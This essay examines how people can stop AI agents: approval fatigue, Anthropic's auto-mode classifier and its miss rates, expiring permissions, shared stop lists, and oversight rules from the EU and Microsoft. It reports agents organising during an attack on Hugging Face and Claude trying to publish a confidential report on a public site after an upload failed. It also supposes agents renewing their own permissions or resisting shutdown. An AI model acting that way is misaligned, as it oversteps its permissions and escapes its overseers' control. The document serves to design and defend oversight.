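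All three benefits depend on a person making the calls and on each call leading to little work. A program that repeats the query automatically, as in Tallinn's objection, removes the limit on how often the system runs. One request can also start hundreds of actions. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's researchers had launched every agent, but the runs were long enough for the agents to find one another and organise. And when a single answer could cause a disaster, as the DNA sequence might, asking half as many such questions roughly halves the risk but doesn't make any of them safe to ask.

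### Does competition remove the human step?

Gwern argues that people won't keep approving and carrying out an AI's suggestions for long, because users of systems that act for themselves will outcompete them. Part of the argument is simple arithmetic about delays. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, removing the person makes it

1 / (1 − h)

times as fast. At 10%, the gain is only about 11%. At 50%, the process becomes twice as fast. A trading firm in that position that kept the person could never more than double its speed, however good its software became.

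The person's share also grows as the software improves. The table assumes that a person takes ten seconds to check each decision.

| Software's time | Total time | Person's share | Speed without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 100 seconds | 10% | 1.1 times as fast |
| 9 seconds | 19 seconds | 53% | 2.1 times as fast |
| 0.9 seconds | 10.9 seconds | 92% | 12 times as fast |

The person does the same work in every row, but the slowdown from keeping them involved grows from trivial to severe. The same reasoning applies to the start of a run, because waiting for someone to think of a request also causes delay.

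Gwern adds that people become worse at checking a system's answers. Users check less when they trust the system, and drivers who follow directions lose the skill to notice a bad route. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, people at first contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they choose their own data and experiments, but this argument concerns what a system does during a run, not what starts it.

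The arithmetic matters only for tasks where speed is important. A doctor who spends ten minutes reviewing a six-month treatment, for example, adds almost nothing to its length. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

In emails with Tallinn about what the first general AI would look like, Karnofsky called software that makes suggestions "the right default expectation", because such software had been the most useful and the safest for people. Yudkowsky replied that most code doesn't make suggestions to anyone, and that people overestimate how much does because they only see the software they interact with.

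In 2012, Karnofsky also considered the objection that rival teams would race to release AI agents to gain power. He thought anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and recommended security measures to stop them. He expected people to drop some steps of human review, but only after it was clear that the steps worked as intended. So he and Gwern both expected the human role to shrink, but they disagreed about whether evidence of safety or competitive pressure would come first.

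In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) later gave up a related guess, that the difference between tools and agents might explain why few experts seemed worried about AI. This change concerned only his explanation of the experts' views, so it leaves open how he then expected AI to develop.

By 2026, builders had removed many steps that required a human but kept some of the most important ones. Gwern was right about the direction. Agents also spread before they were reliable, which fits the competitive account better than Karnofsky's. But some remaining limits, such as requiring the owner to approve each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, are close to what Karnofsky had in mind.

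Gwern's own arithmetic helps explain this mixture. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 actions of five seconds each, and its user needs 20 seconds to approve each one. The approvals take 2,000 of the 2,500 seconds, so dropping them makes the job five times as fast. Suppose another agent spends 500 seconds finding a television and asks for one 20-second approval before buying it. Dropping that approval would save less than 4% of the time, and a mistake could cost the user hundreds of dollars. A company competing on speed has a strong reason to remove the approvals in the first case but very little reason to do so in the second, at least until people want their agents to make hundreds of purchases a day.

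## Does human initiation of each call give people a place to stop the system?

If a system did nothing until a person made the next call, people could stop it just by leaving it alone. This is probably the best safety argument for query-driven systems, since it applies even if some of their answers are harmful. It has four premises:

1. Nothing happens without a call.
2. People control the calls.
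3. People see enough to know when to withhold the next call.
4. Nothing that an earlier call started is still running.

The 2012 route planner satisfies all four. Most agents fail at least one, so their users can't rely on silence to stop them.

### Who can withhold a call?

A language model does nothing without a call, but its earlier outputs can keep having effects without further calls. If a shop asks an agent to keep lamps in stock, the agent might write an ordinary script that cron runs every night to order more. Blocking every call to the model wouldn't stop those orders.

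People also control fewer of the calls than the argument assumes. The harness makes nearly all the calls within a run, so anyone who wants to withhold one has to interrupt the harness. Even when people make every call, the person who wants to stop may not be the one making the next call. Suppose 1,000 employees share a chatbot and each has a 1% chance of using it in any given hour. The chance that it gets no calls in an hour is

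0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

A manager who discovered that the chatbot was giving dangerous advice would have to block access or switch off the server, because the chatbot would still advise other people if the manager merely stopped using it.

Whoever runs the service has much more control. If all of a company's agents call a model with the same API key, the company can revoke the key, and every agent will fail at its next call. The agents can't get around this unless they find another key or model. In this case the call is a place to stop the system, but revoking the key works equally well if a timer starts the runs.

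### Off unless someone acts

A query-driven system runs only when someone calls it, whereas someone has to intervene to stop a scheduled one. Railways use a similar default to the query-driven system in the dead man's handle, a control that a train driver has to keep holding. If the driver collapses, the train brakes without anyone having to notice the problem or decide what to do.

To stop a scheduled job, someone has to remember that it exists, find where it is set up and have permission to change it. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone does all this, the job has a 48% chance of still running after a week and a 4% chance after a month.

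The difference matters most when people are absent or unaware of a problem. A query-driven system does nothing until someone sends a query, whereas a scheduled system keeps running unless someone stops it, even if its owner is silent only because of illness.

A system is safer off by default only if unwanted work would do more harm than missed work. Nightly backups, like a car's stability control, should work without a request, even while the owner is on holiday. An agent that can spend money or delete files can usually do more harm unattended than a program that only copies files.

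### A shop owner goes quiet

For example, a shop owner might have an assistant that checks the shop's email and orders every half hour. It also has two scheduled jobs, a sales report at two every morning and an order for lamps at nine every Friday. On Monday morning the owner asks it to improve the online shop, and it starts three subagents. At noon the owner stops sending messages.

| Part of the system | What happens if the owner stays silent | What the owner must do to stop it |
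|---|---|---|
| The conversation | It stays idle | Nothing |
| Half-hourly check | It runs 48 times a day | Switch off the check |
| Nightly sales report | It runs every morning | Delete the schedule |
| Friday lamp order | It buys more lamps | Delete the schedule before Friday |
| Subagent comparing suppliers | It finishes in 20 minutes | Cancel the run or wait |
| Subagent rewriting 400 product pages | It finishes in three hours | Cancel the run and deal with the half-finished work |
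| Subagent negotiating with a supplier | It continues while replies arrive | Cancel the run and tell the supplier |

By noon on Friday, the assistant will have run 192 checks, sent four reports and placed one order. That makes 197 runs since the owner's last message, not counting subagents or anything the checks started. If the chat window hides the checks, as OpenClaw's does by default, the assistant may look idle.

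The order in which the owner cancels things also matters. If the owner cancels the subagents first, the next half-hourly check might find the product pages unfinished and start a new subagent to complete them. It is safer to switch off the check and the schedules first, then cancel the subagents, and finally look for anything they left behind, such as a background command or a new schedule. The owner should also withdraw the assistant's access to the shop's accounts, in case a forgotten job still uses them.

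Stopping a run partway can cause problems. If the second subagent has updated the prices on 150 of the 400 pages, cancelling it leaves the shop with two sets of prices. As with a moving robot, the safest way to stop the system may be to let it do a little more work first.

### Why people stop reading approvals

A builder can restore some human control within a run by having the harness wait for approval before each action, as Claude Code used to do by default for commands and file changes. But approval can prevent harm only if the person pays attention to the request. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a form of it called "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving.

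In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these approvals with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they were inattentive, because most of the requests were probably for safe commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem willing to say no when the question is about what they want done, though a plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command.

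Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on coding tasks in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

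Auto mode also caught most of the commands that the testers caught. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. But even if the testers had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

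Users' inattention is understandable because reading a request carefully so rarely reveals a danger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for about five and a half hours for every dangerous command that comes up.

An approval also confirms that somebody is there, even if the user gives it without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated check, lists as a drawback of approvals that a user can't start a large task and walk away, because Claude keeps asking for permission. That is an advantage for someone who wants the system to stop when nobody responds, since the run halts at the next request if the user leaves. The experiment measured how well people judge commands, so its results don't include this benefit.

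Removing approval steps gives people fewer places to stop the system. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions under auto mode as under the previous default. Users get more done, but a forgotten run will also get further before it needs their input.

### Asking only about actions that can't be undone

One substitute is to ask for approval only when an action would be hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before work begins. This lets people weigh in on overall strategy, where Anthropic finds they most want to exercise judgement.

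Asking less often may not be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. A good request would also have to make clear what is at stake, for example "this will delete the customer database and there is no backup".

The system also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Auto mode uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that affect things outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

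Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. Uploading a file is routine, but whether it can be undone can depend on the destination, since nobody can be sure of recalling a confidential report once strangers have copied it.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a harder test, which used 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because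 that experiment used clearly dangerous commands. A person who knew what they had meant to allow would presumably do better on the ambiguous cases, but only if they read the request.

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission makes a scheduled system stop unless someone renews it. Claude Code's loop, which deletes itself after seven days, is a simple version. The bound on unattended running is easy to calculate. Let T be how long a permission lasts and D the longest that a single run can take. If the harness checks the permission only when a run starts, a run could begin just before the permission expires, so everything stops within

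T + D

of the last renewal. With a seven-day permission and a one-hour limit on runs, the longest the system can continue without a person is seven days and one hour. If the harness also checks before every call, D shrinks to the length of one call and the action that follows it.

A shorter permission gives a tighter bound but requires more renewals. For the shop's half-hourly check, the choice looks like this:

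| Permission lasts | Most checks after the last renewal | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 48 | 365 |
| 7 days | 336 | 52 |
| 30 days | 1,440 | 12 |

With ten standing instructions and permissions that expire weekly, the owner would face 520 renewals a year and would probably start approving them without reading. Even then, the system would stop soon after the owner disappeared, so inattention weakens renewals less than it weakens approvals that depend on somebody spotting a dangerous command. Short permissions make sense for the lamp order, and much longer ones for backups.

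The bound fails if an agent can renew its own permission or give a fresh one to another agent. Suppose the main agent has a seven-day permission and, just before it expires, starts a subagent with a new one. If each subagent does the same, a system with three levels of subagents could run for 28 days, and one with no limit on levels could run forever. Each subagent's permission therefore has to expire no later than that of the agent that started it.

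### Budgets and stop commands

A spending limit also stops a forgotten system eventually. If each half-hourly check costs five cents, a $50 budget lasts about 21 days. But cost is a poor measure of harm. Comparing suppliers might cost $20 and do no damage, while a command that deletes the shop's order history might cost less than a cent. All the agents have to share the budget, which is most useful against runaway loops, where an agent keeps doing something fairly harmless at great expense.

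None of these limits helps much when the owner notices a problem and wants to stop everything immediately. That requires a stop command that reaches every run the original run started, directly or through other runs.

Stopping agents by messaging each one in turn isn't reliable. In the conference example, with 85 agents, an agent near the end of the list could start another one before the stop message reached it. A better design gives every run the number of the request at the top of its tree. Before each call, the harness checks for that number on a shared list of stopped requests. Once the owner adds the number to the list, no run in the tree can make another call or start another agent, even if nobody knows how many agents there are. If the harness can't reach the list, it should refuse to make the call, so that a fault stops the agents too.

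This relies on the fact that a language model does nothing without a call, but has a program withhold the call. The person makes one decision, and the program does the thousands of checks that would bore a person. To cover the shop, the half-hourly check and the scheduled jobs would need to be on the same list, since the Monday request didn't start them.

This would not stop everything. A command that is already running needs a separate signal to end it, and the script that orders lamps through cron makes no calls to a model. An agent at another company won't check the shop's list unless the two companies have agreed on a way to pass the stop command along. If the supplier's agent has already shipped the lamps, somebody has to send them back.

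A stop command depends on someone noticing a problem, but an expiring permission stops the system even if nobody does. A system with both would be easier to stop than many query-driven ones, including the chatbot with 1,000 users.

### What laws and companies require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan. Builders must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

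Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to start each run or approve each action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, in most cases at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU's human oversight duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, a law firm commentary, lists human oversight among the obligations that lawmakers planned to delay from summer 2026. Members of the European Parliament voted for the delay on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the final text that month, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk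 AI system rules* (2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Even then, many coding agents and personal assistants will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

Anthropic has argued against rules that require human approval of every action. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes its view that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would rather have regulators ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Resilient Cyber agrees with Anthropic that experienced users who approve less and interrupt more have deliberately changed strategy.

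*Approval is not oversight*, an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, accepts Anthropic's evidence but draws a stricter conclusion. It describes a series of approvals as a queue that people learn to clear. On this view, real oversight is a boundary that someone sets in advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happened inside it, and asking the model to respect the boundary isn't enough. The shared stop list and the expiring permission fit this view well, since both work regardless of the model's output.

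Anthropic seems to have had a commercial reason to make human review look bad, although *Unless* considers it the company least likely to have one. Anthropic published the figures when it was replacing human review with its own automated check, and customers who approve less can run more agents for longer. This doesn't make the experiment's results false, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat it, preferably with people working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

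The evidence is strong enough to reject a rule that relies on people to read hundreds of requests a day, but it doesn't support letting agents run indefinitely without anyone present. For example, a regulator could require permissions to expire but not require anyone to approve individual commands.

Microsoft has focused on how the model should behave when someone tries to stop it. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that would prohibit its in-house models from resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The draft would also bar models from expanding their own goals and require any subagents to follow at least the same safety limits and honour shutdown instructions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the attack on Hugging Face was a "warning shot", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft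 drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown could help where a harness leaves gaps, for instance if an agent could use the scheduler to restart itself. But the training may not work perfectly, so builders would still need a stop mechanism outside the model. The shutdown rule also takes effect only when somebody gives the instruction, so it would help the shop's owner stop the three subagents but wouldn't cancel a Friday order that everyone had forgotten.
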